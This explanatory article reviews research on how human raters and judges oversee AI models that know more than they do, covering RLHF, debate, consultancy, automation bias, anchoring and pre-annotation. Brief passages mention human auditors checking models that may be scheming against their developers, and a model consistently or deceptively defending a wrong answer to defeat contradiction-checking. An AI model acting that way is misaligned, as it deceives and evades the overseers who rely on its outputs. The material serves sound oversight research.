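# What human-computer interaction research says about human oversight of AI models more capable than their overseers

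## What do human overseers of AI do, and what has interface research studied?

Human overseers of artificial intelligence (AI) are people whose judgment helps to train, evaluate or check AI models. Most are either raters, who score or compare a model's outputs, or judges, who read arguments from AI models and decide which side is right. Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the study of how people work with machines and how the design of an interface changes what they do. In the 1940s, the older, related field of human factors research began studying people who supervise equipment. Much of what the two fields have found concerns how such supervision fails. Developers of AI models now depend on the same kind of supervision, but a model may be far more capable at the task than the person checking it, a problem that pilots and radar operators seldom faced.

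### How a rating becomes a training signal

A person with no training in biology might have to check a language model's answer to a graduate-level question like this one. A laboratory disables a gene in zebrafish by mutation, and the fish develop normally. It then injects ordinary zebrafish with a reagent that blocks production of the same gene's protein, and they develop with defects. The reagent does no harm when injected into the mutant fish. Why do two ways of removing the same protein give such different results?

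The model produces two answers. Answer A is that the reagent damages something besides its target. Answer B is that the mutant fish make up for the missing protein by making related genes more active. B is right, and the question contains a clue, since a reagent that damaged something else should have harmed the mutants too. But A is simple and sounds like common sense, so a non-expert could easily prefer it.

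Developers use that preference in training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes in three stages. They first fine-tune a model on examples of good answers. Next, they have it write several answers to each prompt, ask people which they prefer, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. Finally, they train the first model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, this way.

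The reward model gives each answer a number, r. In the usual version, the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two numbers fixes the predicted chance that a rater prefers A to B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A gap of zero means an even chance, a gap of 1 about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training moves the numbers until the predicted chances fit the raters' recorded choices as closely as possible. The last stage then looks for the model that maximises

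average r − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model)

where the KL term measures how far the new model's output probabilities have drifted from those of a reference model, and β sets the price of drifting. Some methods skip the separate reward model; the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) groups them as direct-alignment algorithms, which optimise the same objective straight from the pairwise comparisons. In either case developers repeat the process, with fresh comparisons and revised policies, for as long as they maintain the model.

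These formulas do not include correctness. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats human choices as noisy, partial observations of a hidden reward function, and whether the noise matters depends on its kind. Suppose 80% of careful raters would choose answer B. If one rating in ten then flips at random, B's share falls to 74% and the gap in r shrinks from about 1.4 to about 1.05, but B still wins. If most raters instead share a taste for the simpler-sounding answer, A wins, and more data from the same raters only reinforces that result. A better reward model also doesn't help when the rater cannot see what matters. As *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out, an answer's quality may not be a function of what the rater can see, and lacking time or attention has much the same effect as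 lacking information.

Developers have since handed much of the comparing to other AI models. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, people write a list of principles and a model uses them to compare answers. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) groups it with character training, which also combines written principles with AI-generated feedback. AI ratings are cheap and plentiful, though they may carry the biases of the model that makes them. People still write the rules, check samples of AI ratings against human ones, and investigate disagreements. Using AI raters doesn't remove the need for judgment. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that written principles, like preference data, shift the alignment problem into the specification. A principle that favours answers consistent with all the evidence should lead a competent AI rater to B, while one that favours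 answers a layperson finds clear may lead it to A. A non-expert who audits the AI rater's verdict on the zebrafish faces the same question they couldn't answer before.

### Checking a model that knows more than its overseer

Ordinary RLHF assumes that people can more or less tell good behaviour from bad. In her talk *Scalable Oversight*, Google DeepMind researcher Sophie Bridgers contrasts this with scalable oversight, which concerns models for which that assumption no longer holds. Scalable oversight methods use AI help to let a weaker overseer supervise a stronger model. Google DeepMind calls this amplified oversight.

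The simplest such method is rater assistance. Before the non-expert decides about the zebrafish, another AI model might list the facts that each answer has to explain, or criticise both answers. In hybridisation, the developer sends each case to whichever rater is more likely to get it right, a person or an AI, or combines their ratings. Both methods aim for complementarity, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone.

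To test whether any such method works, researchers need tasks with known answers that the overseer could not have reached unaided. Sandwiching uses tasks on which the model is more capable than the test overseers but less capable than experts. Non-experts work on the zebrafish question with whatever help the method allows, and biologists who took no part in that work grade the result. Because the design requires experts who are more capable than the model, fewer tasks are suitable as models improve.

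In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. The judge's verdict is the training signal, and one model's win is the other's loss. The model defending A might argue, truthfully, that such reagents often have side effects. Its opponent can reply that side effects would have shown up in the mutant fish as well. A judge who would never have thought of that reply can still check it against the question. Debate works only if defending a falsehood against a capable opponent is harder than exposing one.

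In consultancy, a single model argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, with no opponent. The judge asks it questions and then decides. Researchers use consultancy as a baseline to measure how much a second, opposing model helps the judge in debate. In open consultancy, the model chooses which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use a chatbot. When the assigned answer is picked at random from two options, a judge who always believes the consultant is right half the time. In open consultancy, the same judge is right as often as the model is, so a good score may reflect the model's knowledge rather than the judge's skill.

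### What research on people and automation studied

One of the first problems studied in this research was how well people monitor radar. Operators in the Second World War watched screens for hours, waiting for a faint echo that might never come, and they missed more echoes as the watch went on. This decline in detecting rare signals over the course of a monitoring task is called the vigilance decrement. A rater who reads a false biology answer after passing two hundred sound ones in a row is doing a similar job.

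Autopilots and warning systems turned much of a pilot's work from flying into supervising. The term "automation bias" comes from cockpit research and means the tendency to accept a machine's answer and give too little weight to evidence against it. It can lead a pilot to act wrongly, by following a false alarm that the instruments contradict, or to fail to act, by overlooking a fault because no alarm sounded. The non-expert who accepts answer A because the model gave it, and passes over the healthy mutant fish, shows the same bias.

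Clinical decision aids are programs that suggest a diagnosis or a dose from a scan or a patient's record. The doctor usually has an opinion too, and it can matter which opinion comes first. Anchoring is the influence of the first value or answer a person sees on their later judgment. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. According to *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (2023), confirmation bias can arise when people start from a given decision and work backwards to justify it, and looking at the evidence before the recommendation can reduce it. The paper also describes a subtler mistake, in which a clinician forms a view from a patient's data, sees that an AI system agrees, and counts the agreement as new evidence, although the system had only the same data.

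Researchers divide the resulting errors into two kinds. Over-reliance is accepting a machine's answer when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Reducing one can easily increase the other, since a warning that makes doctors doubt a program's bad advice may also make them doubt its good advice. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means relying on the machine when one should, though definitions differ on when that is.

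Most of these settings met two conditions that the research largely took for granted. First, someone could eventually tell whether the person or the machine had been right, because the aircraft landed or a biopsy came back. Second, the machine's errors did not depend on what the person checking it would miss. A faulty altimeter, for example, did not fail specifically in ways that pilots overlook. The first condition may not hold for superhuman models. RLHF weakens the second by design, because training rewards whatever a rater approves, including errors the rater does not notice.

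### Who brought the two fields together

The case for joining research on AI oversight with research on people goes back to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an essay Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell wrote at OpenAI. They argue that people cannot write down precise rules for what they value, so developers have to ask them about particular cases and train on the replies. Some replies will be wrong because people have biases, lack specialist knowledge, or don't have time for the reasoning a question needs. Irving and Askell add that a system trained this way might have no notion of truth apart from what people say is best, so it can mislead without intending to deceive. How badly it misleads depends partly on human psychology, which machine-learning researchers are not trained to measure.

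Irving and Askell's main example is debate. They hope that the most convincing argument will generally be the true one, but they treat this as a hypothesis about judges. Judges who change their minds when someone points out a bias get better answers from debate than they could reach alone, but those who welcome whatever supports their existing view reward debaters for supplying it. Debate would therefore amplify a judge's strengths or weaknesses, and Irving and Askell suspect that it helps if the judge's ability is above some threshold and harms if it is below. This is only an intuition, and they allow that the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges would often fall short.

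In 2019 no AI system could hold such a debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell borrowed from HCI the "Wizard of Oz" technique, in which a person plays the part of a machine that does not exist yet. Two experts would debate before a lay judge, with one of them defending a falsehood. Irving and Askell wanted questions with a known answer and a plausible wrong one, some facts that the judge could check, and no telltale signs of lying, such as a long pause. They also wanted the full argument to be too long for the debate, so that neither side could write out a proof. The zebrafish question does not meet this last requirement because its decisive argument fits in one sentence, which will rarely be true of the questions that scalable oversight is meant for.

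Much of the essay lists open questions, including whether researchers can pick out good judges without already knowing the answers, whether skill at judging carries over from one subject to another, and whether groups judge better than individuals. On the last question, Irving and Askell cite Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that majority voting can raise or lower accuracy, depending on how accurate each judge is. With eleven independent judges, the majority is right about 75% of the time if each judge has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 25% of the time if each has a 40% chance.

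Irving is now chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), where a group has extended the argument from debate to all human supervision. *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, starts by observing that developers rely on human judgment at every stage, from choosing training data to monitoring systems in use, but that researchers have done little to study the cognitive and social properties of that judgment. The paper names five bottlenecks.

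The first is biased and context-sensitive judgment, which includes anchoring and confirmation bias. The second is limited attention and throughput, which was the radar operator's problem and is made worse by models that write faster than anyone can read. Research on automation has less to offer on the third, plural and contested values, because pilots agreed that the plane should land safely, whereas raters may disagree about what a good answer is. The fourth is limited counterfactual reasoning, which matters when an overseer has to judge an action by what the alternatives would have led to. The fifth is expertise-limited verification, which is the position of the non-expert with the zebrafish. The older studies are a doubtful guide to this limit because pilots and doctors had trained for the task that the machine was helping with.

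*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* attributes much of the difficulty of alignment to computation. It cites a proof that checking even simple properties of one class of transformer, the type of network behind language models, is in general intractable. Better human raters would not change that, but developers rely on human judgment partly because there is no general procedure for certifying models. That judgment matters for more than training data. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that developers who leave alignment research to AI agents could come to believe that a dangerously misaligned model is safe, even if no agent tried to sabotage the work.

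Cognitive scientists have also begun to organise around AI alignment. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a 2026 workshop proposal, Voudouris and colleagues ask what human feedback measures, given that irrelevant alternatives shift people's preferences and that people often stop searching at the first option that seems good enough. AISI's Alignment Project, which set out to draw in experts from other fields (*Bringing more expertise to bear on alignment*), has turned such questions into a research agenda, *Cognitive Science*. The agenda is about how raters' judgments can train a model to produce good outputs when the model has more expertise than the raters, who may have help from weaker AI systems. Its proposals include giving more weight to confident raters, letting raters talk before they vote, and letting them question the model. It assumes that each output has a quality that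 someone could in theory know, even if nobody can see it at once, which preserves a weak form of the older research's first condition.

It drops the second condition when it discusses human auditors of models that may be scheming, or working covertly against their developers. Automated filters would flag suspicious activity, and people would confirm any disruptive response. AISI expects these auditors to face unfamiliar code and cases that are nearly all harmless, and it wants to test how well real people cope.

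## Do human raters defer to the models they are checking?

Automation bias produces commission errors (following a machine's wrong advice) and omission errors (missing what the machine fails to report). In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured both in a simulated flight by comparing people who had a computer's help with people who did the same job alone.

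### Errors that come with the help

Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and watched a set of gauges for readings in the red. Half of them also had a monitoring computer that announced these events and told them which button to press. The experimenters told this half that the computer was very reliable but not perfect, and that the map and gauges were always right. Of 100 events, the computer missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

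According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), students with the computer obeyed about 65% of its wrong instructions and overlooked about 41% of the events it had missed. Students without it overlooked 3% of those same events. Skitka, in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on this research, gives the counts behind the percentages, from which one can work out the average number of correct responses:

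| What the computer did | Events | Correct, with computer | Correct, without computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Missed the event | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The unaided group has full marks in the third row because it had no instruction to obey and so nothing to get wrong.

The computer helped, raising the total by five events. But a student who always followed it without looking at a gauge would have scored 88, and the aided students averaged 88.7, so their supervision added less than one correct response in a hundred. A student who took the computer's advice as a prompt to check the gauges could have scored close to 100.

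Too much faith in the computer doesn't explain this, because the aided students thought on average that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Students who felt the computer had taken over responsibility for the map and gauges made more errors of both kinds. The help didn't obviously free the aided students' attention for other work, because they were no better with the joystick than the unaided group and reported as much effort.

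Experienced pilots behaved in much the same way. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alert system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all of them shut the engine down, although they later wrote in a questionnaire that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

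Skitka also tested several remedies on 144 students who worked alone or in pairs. Working in pairs made no difference, nor did showing the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the computer or telling students in training that they must check each instruction. Training students about commission and omission errors and how to avoid them cut commission errors from 3.8 out of six to 2.6 but did not change omission errors. This is discouraging for rating platforms, because a reminder to check carefully is the easiest thing to add to a rating page.

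Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed two decades of such studies in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and attributed the results to how people divide their attention. When people have several tasks at once, they shift attention away from the one a machine seems to be handling. They may stop looking at the raw information, or look at it without taking it in. Parasuraman and Manzey found the effect in experts as well as novices, and concluded that neither practice nor instructions prevent it. Skitka's training result suggests that the right instructions can at least reduce commission errors, though students who had that training still followed more than 40% of the machine's wrong directions.

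Competing tasks explain poor checking better for an operator in a cockpit with a joystick, a map and four gauges than for a rater with one answer on the screen and time to read it. If competing tasks were the only cause, someone with nothing else to do would check properly.

### Doctors with wrong advice

A recent trial comes closer to a rater's position, because the advice was in ordinary prose and the person receiving it could study each case. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the trial, which ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course worked through six invented cases. They could consult OpenAI's GPT-4o, and about 70% did. One group saw error-free suggestions. The researchers planted clinically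 significant errors in the other group's suggestions, and that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, specified errors in only some of the cases. Patel, who writes a newsletter on medical technology, reports that three of the six had errors, and that scores averaged 73.3% in the group given the flawed advice and 84.9% in the group given advice without the errors. He also reports a drop of 14 percentage points, presumably after statistical adjustment, since the two averages differ by only 11.6. If the averages cover all six cases, and the groups did equally well on the three where both got sound advice, the unadjusted gap on the other three would be about 23 points.

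The trial is good evidence that wrong advice does harm even when doctors have had training and are free to ignore it, but weaker evidence about the size of automation bias. Both groups had GPT-4o, so the trial compares bad advice with good advice. The physicians with the flawed version may have done worse partly because they lacked good advice, and not only because bad advice misled them. A third group with no AI would have shown how much of the gap came from each. The trial also can't show whether the 20-hour course helped, because everyone had taken it.

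### An encouraging result and a second look at it

Someone rating a language model on an unfamiliar subject may have neither the students' always-correct gauges nor the doctors' medical training. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, reported an early sandwiching experiment suggesting that such people can still do well. Participants who chatted with an unreliable language model before answering did substantially better than the model alone and better than they had done unaided.

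Some of the questions came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. The others came from QuALITY, which asks about long stories that participants didn't have time to read in full. Bowman and colleagues thought participants succeeded partly by cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts. If so, even ordinary conversation would let a weaker overseer find a stronger model's mistakes.

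Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, went back to the transcripts and found that longer conversations on MMLU tended to end in worse answers, the opposite of what might be expected if cross-examination was what helped. Participants who ended up right had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, against 5.6 for those who ended up wrong, and people who sent none did best. Each additional message was associated with a fall of about 7% in the odds of a correct answer. The same pattern appeared in a replication that Bowman's team had run with a stronger model.

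Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants followed a simple rule of answering the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. This rule can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, even if the person never examines the model's arguments. Suppose a participant knows the answers to 30% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, while the model gets 60% right both on the questions the participant knows and on the others. The participant alone would average 47.5%, while following the rule would average 72%.

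Person alone: 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.25 = 47.5%

Model alone: 60%

Person using the rule: 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 72%

The 12-point gain over the model comes entirely from questions that the participant knows and the model gets wrong, which are 12% of the total (0.30 × 0.40). If a better model is right on 98% of the questions the participant knows, the gain falls to 0.6 points (0.30 × 0.02). This holds even if the model still makes many mistakes on the other questions, because the participant accepts all of those mistakes. The rule therefore works worst when the model is more capable than its overseer, which is the case scalable oversight is meant for.

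The transcripts don't prove that participants used the rule. Hard questions probably lead to longer conversations and more wrong answers, so length and failure could be linked even if every extra message helped a little. The rule also doesn't explain the results on QuALITY, where participants beat the model even though they could seldom have known the answer in advance and message counts had no clear relation to accuracy. They may have had some skill with the stories that the model lacked. Recchia and colleagues claim only that the rule probably contributed to the success, and their analysis supports no stronger claim.

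### Checking answers without expertise

A more direct test is to choose questions whose answers participants are unlikely to know. Recchia and colleagues did this with 192 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each person answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Participants stated how likely they thought each option was to be correct, questioned an early version of GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then revised their estimates. They knew that the model was usually right but not always. When asked the questions directly, the model got exactly three of each participant's four right.

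The instructions included the interrogation techniques that had seemed to work in the Anthropic experiment, such as asking for facts before asking for an answer. Before the conversation, half of the participants also read two short arguments by the model, one for each option, which were intended to counteract confirmation bias.

The extended version, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues' *Confirmation bias* (2025), reports that participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards. The model alone was right 75% of the time. Participants who had not read the two arguments reached 69%, significantly below the model, and those who had read them reached 73%, not significantly different from the model. Reading the arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy. Half of the participants knew they could earn a bonus if their questioning strategy proved useful to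 an AI system, but this had no significant effect.

Those averages combine two kinds of mistake. The model's first answer, which the researchers had obtained before the experiment, was wrong once for each of the 192 participants, and participants got 72 of those questions right. An overall accuracy of 71% means that they got about 100 questions wrong where the model's first answer had been right. Their final answers differed from the model's first answer in more cases where it was right than where it was wrong.

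In 20 of the 72 questions that participants got right, the model supported the correct option in the conversation, so the participant had no error to catch. In 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or did both. The remaining 12 were mostly slips of the mouse or lucky guesses. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that was consistently wrong or competent at deception.

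The two arguments may still have helped. In an analysis the researchers had not planned, participants who read them were more accurate when the model was wrong (p < 0.001), with no matching loss of accuracy when it was right. They also moved less towards the model's answer. The average shift would have taken someone who began undecided to about 74% confidence in that answer, compared with 83% among participants who had not read the arguments. The result needs replication because the analysis was unplanned, and the 2026 paper's conclusions do not depend on it.

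Participants from Prolific spent only about seven minutes on each question and had no outside source to consult. The main experiment removed both limits. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, on the same four subjects. For each question, a freelancer gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasons, gave a second estimate, researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of six questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.

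The freelancers with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.19). Both groups would have done about as well by accepting every answer unread, although their research would have taken about 1,700 hours in total if everyone had used the full 20 minutes. Among the first 67 participants, those with the list did significantly worse than those without it. There was no such difference among the other 39, who received a bonus for each correct answer and did not have to use the full time.

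The list failed partly because the model that made the mistake also wrote the list. For the 12 questions GPT-4 answered wrongly, experts judged that, on average, only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer. Among suggestions GPT-4 marked as high priority, the figure was 55%. Each list contained at least one useful suggestion, but the freelancers couldn't tell which suggestions were useful, and following up a useful one could take a long time.

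More worryingly, freelancers in both groups were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research than after first reading it, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence grew more when the answer was right, so the research was of some use. But many took finding nothing that contradicted the answer as confirmation. One who did not fully understand a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Recchia and colleagues conclude that seeing the model's answer first triggered confirmation bias, and that people then became more confident in the whole answer when they found support for any part of it.

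### Bias or a reasonable bet?

A freelancer who knows nothing about surgery but has good reason to think GPT-4 is usually right may reasonably accept its answer. Accepting all 48 answers would have given 75% accuracy, slightly better than either group achieved. So agreeing with a wrong answer is not enough to show that a person was biased.

The flight simulator experiment gives the clearest evidence of bias. The students could see the gauges and knew the gauges were always right, so an instruction that contradicted them could not have been the better guess. The best defence of the students is that checking every instruction to catch six bad ones might not have seemed worth the effort while they were also working a joystick. Skipping the checks for that reason would be reasonable, but it would still make them poor supervisors.

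The freelancers had no such gauge, and their growing confidence is harder to interpret. Suppose that 20 minutes of research turns up a contradiction for 40% of wrong answers and, through misunderstanding, for 10% of right ones. Someone who starts out 75% confident and finds no contradiction should become more confident:

(0.75 × 0.90) / (0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.60) ≈ 82%

In this example, research will support six wrong answers in every ten, and people can rationally become more confident in those. It will contradict the other four, which should lower confidence in them to about 43%. Recchia and colleagues averaged confidence in log-odds, a scale on which 50% is 0 and 75% is about 1.1. The average for all the wrong answers should fall from 1.1 to about 0.8 on that scale. Other numbers would change the size of the fall, but informative research must on average lower this measure of confidence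 in wrong answers if people know how reliable their research is. The freelancers' average confidence in wrong answers rose instead.

That points to confirmation bias, though there are two other possible explanations. The freelancers may have been too cautious when they first read GPT-4's answer and only later given it the weight it deserved. Or online sources may have been misleading on those 12 questions. Language models learn largely from online text, so the questions they get wrong may be ones where the pages a layperson finds are also misleading. To distinguish these explanations from confirmation bias, researchers could have a large group investigate the same questions without seeing the model's answer. Recchia and colleagues recruited ten people to work without AI help, but they regard that comparison as exploratory because the group was so small.

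Deference can also be rational without providing any oversight. Someone who accepts everything from a model that is right 75% of the time has an accuracy of 75% and a false-pass rate (the share of wrong outputs accepted as right) of 100%. A second person who accepts 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones is also 75% accurate, since 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.75. Only the second person's verdicts help a developer tell good answers from bad ones. If the model improves until it is right 99% of the time and nothing else changes, the first person's accuracy rises to 99% while the second's rises only to about 80%. A developer who chose raters by accuracy alone would then choose the first person.

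This is why Recchia and colleagues want researchers to compare new oversight methods with open consultancy, where a judge can do well simply by believing the model. When the consultant is instead assigned a random answer to argue for, blind trust looks worse than it would in practice. They knew of no published test with human judges and a frontier model as the consultant in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy. They stress that they tested two simple aids on two-option questions, and that stronger methods or expert judges might do better.

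These experiments used older models. Recchia and colleagues used 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the physicians got advice from GPT-4o, which came out in 2024. Current models can answer far more questions correctly, so deferring to them is more likely to give the right answer on most questions a non-expert might be asked to rate, including ones like the zebrafish problem. The rates of error and deference in these experiments therefore shouldn't be applied to current models. People got past GPT-3.5's mistakes largely because it contradicted itself or gave different answers on different occasions. That may not help with a stronger model, which may give consistent arguments for a wrong answer.

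## Do order, first impressions and style change a rating?

The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' main experiment read GPT-4's answer before they began their research. Psychologists have long studied the effect of a first answer. In an experiment published in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of numbers in front of people and then asked them what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. People who saw the wheel stop on a high number gave higher estimates than people who saw it stop on a low one, even though the wheel had nothing to do with the question.

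Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the first value they see, the anchor, and adjust it towards what they believe. Adjusting takes effort, so they tend to stop at the first value that seems plausible, which is often too close to the anchor.

### Adjusting away from a machine's answer

Unlike the wheel, a model's answer is usually informative, so an overseer should give it some weight. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, proposed a formula that separates sensible weight from anchoring. For a question with two options, A and B, a person's final odds on B are

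odds on B = (evidence ratio)^α × (AI ratio)^β × (prior odds)^γ

The evidence ratio is how much more likely the evidence would be if B were right than if A were. The AI ratio is the same comparison for the AI's answer. If all three exponents are 1, the formula is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs, assuming the evidence and the AI's answer are independent given which of A or B is right. Anchoring on the AI means β is above 1, and confirmation bias means γ is above 1.

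Suppose the non-expert with the zebrafish question starts with no opinion, then notices the healthy mutant fish and judges that clue four times as likely under B as under A. A model that is right 75% of the time says A, which counts three to one against B. The odds on B should then be 4 × 1/3, a probability of about 57%, so the non-expert should pick B. With β at 2, the odds are 4 × 1/9, a probability of about 31%, and the non-expert picks A. If the model were right 95% of the time, even an unbiased person would pick A, because the odds on B would be 4 × 1/19, a probability of about 17%. Anchoring therefore changes fewer verdicts as the model improves, because an unbiased person would also defer to the model more often.

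If anchoring happens because people stop adjusting too soon, more time should reduce it. Rastogi and colleagues tested this by asking 47 people to predict whether students would pass or fail a course, with an AI's prediction on the screen. In eight of the 36 test cases, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction. Participants rejected the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. On the other cases, they disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time however long they had, so extra time didn't make them disagree more in general.

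Giving people longer on everything is expensive, so a second experiment, with 479 people, gave them 25 seconds when the AI was unsure and 10 seconds when it was confident. One group also saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high. The accuracy figures show how little the extra time did by itself:

| Group | AI unsure and wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.8% | 61.9% |
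| AI, about 18 seconds | 36.4% | 61.5% |
| AI, 10 or 25 seconds at random | 36.2% | 61.1% |
| AI, more time when it was unsure | 37.5% | 61.0% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown | 43.8% | 61.9% |

Telling people that the AI was unsure and giving them more time helped them reject its mistakes. They were still 18 points less accurate on the cases the AI got wrong than people who had never seen its prediction, and they did not do significantly better overall than the other groups with AI help. No group saw the AI's confidence without also getting extra time, so we can't tell which of the two mattered. The researchers also told participants that the AI was 85% accurate when it was right on only 60% of the test cases, so some of their deference was a reasonable response to false information. The method depends on the AI being unsure when it is wrong, because people get the least time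 when the AI is confident.

For numerical estimates, researchers measure the pull of advice by how far a person moves towards it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − own estimate) / (advice − own estimate)

A pathologist might judge that 20% of the cells in a tissue image are tumour cells, see an AI estimate of 40%, and settle on 29%. The weight given to the AI's estimate is 9/20, or 0.45, so the final answer is still closer to the pathologist's first estimate, but it has crossed 25%, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing. If the first estimate was right, this partial adjustment leads the pathologist to accept a sample they would have correctly rejected.

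Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, and again two weeks later with an AI's help. In 38 of the 560 aided estimates, wrong advice reversed a correct judgment about whether an image was above or below the 25% threshold, while good advice corrected a wrong judgment in 29. The aided estimates were nevertheless closer to the truth on average. In a statistical model of the experts' final answers, their own earlier estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. When the experts had only 10 seconds, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48.

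As Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge, a weight near one half is not evidence of bias, because averaging one's own estimate with advice is generally sensible when the advice is independent and well meant. The method may also exaggerate the AI's influence. An expert who ignored the AI and re-examined the image would still give an estimate somewhat like the AI's, because both were assessing the same tumour. A comparison group that examined the images twice without help would have shown how much of the 0.44 came from this resemblance.

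Anchors also seem to influence people more when they come before the relevant information. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people who saw an anchor first gave estimates that covered 51% of the distance from the anchor to the true value, compared with 68% for people who saw it after the information. The size of this effect is uncertain, because the preprint reports a smaller effect than its averages imply, and its study plan is available only on request. Anchors shown last still influenced estimates, so putting the AI's answer at the end may weaken anchoring without removing it.

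### Labels that a model suggests first

Many datasets now begin with pre-annotation, in which a model labels each item and people check or correct the labels. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how this affects the labels in an experiment with 410 crowdworkers. The workers read excerpts from community conversations about COVID-19 in New York and marked each one's themes, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family. Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

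The majority of workers chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had assigned when they saw no suggestions, and between 81% and 87% when they saw GPT-4's suggestions, depending on how the page displayed them. All five workers agreed with GPT-4 on 8% of its themes when they worked unaided and on 38% when the page had already highlighted its choices. The suggestions made workers more confident that they understood the task. They did not make anyone faster, although workers who saw them also spent some time rating them.

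This changed what the dataset appeared to show about the conversations. The theme of basing vaccine decisions on data appeared in four excerpts when people worked alone and in 19 when they had seen GPT-4's suggestions. It also made GPT-4 look more accurate. Schroeder and colleagues scored the model with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses correct labels or adds wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels it had influenced. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the researchers also scored it against labels it had influenced. Neither model had changed, so the increases came only from people accepting the models' suggestions.

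The themes were a matter of interpretation, and GPT-4 may have been right about some that unaided workers missed. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared models and crowdworkers with other human coders across 14 papers. Agreement with those coders averaged 0.33 for the models and 0.20 for the crowdworkers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So a crowdworker who moves towards a model's label may be moving towards the label a more careful person would have chosen. But researchers should be able to use a test set to find a model's mistakes, and they can't do that with labels copied from the model, even if most of those labels are right.

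Some tasks show a smaller effect. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators marked the emotions in short texts. When they couldn't see a model's labels, they agreed with it only slightly less often, and the work took about 50% longer. Two people are too few to settle much, but the result suggests why developers keep using pre-annotation.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) used a task with definite answers, so its results can distinguish anchoring on an error from learning something. The 2,784 participants checked figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. They caught 82% of slips such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the rules for valid figures to recognise. A more capable model will make fewer slips like swapped digits, which leaves its overseers with the errors they are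 worst at catching.

Beck and colleagues also tested whether first impressions of the AI last. The first three suggestions were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others, but this made no meaningful difference to how people handled the next seven. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which a good first impression did increase over-reliance, so the effect may depend on the task or on how long the first impression has to form. People's general attitudes mattered more in Beck's experiment, where those most favourable to AI let more of its errors through. Half of the participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one, and they rejected fewer than the other half did. A rating page that asks for a reason only when the rater disagrees with the model might have the same effect.

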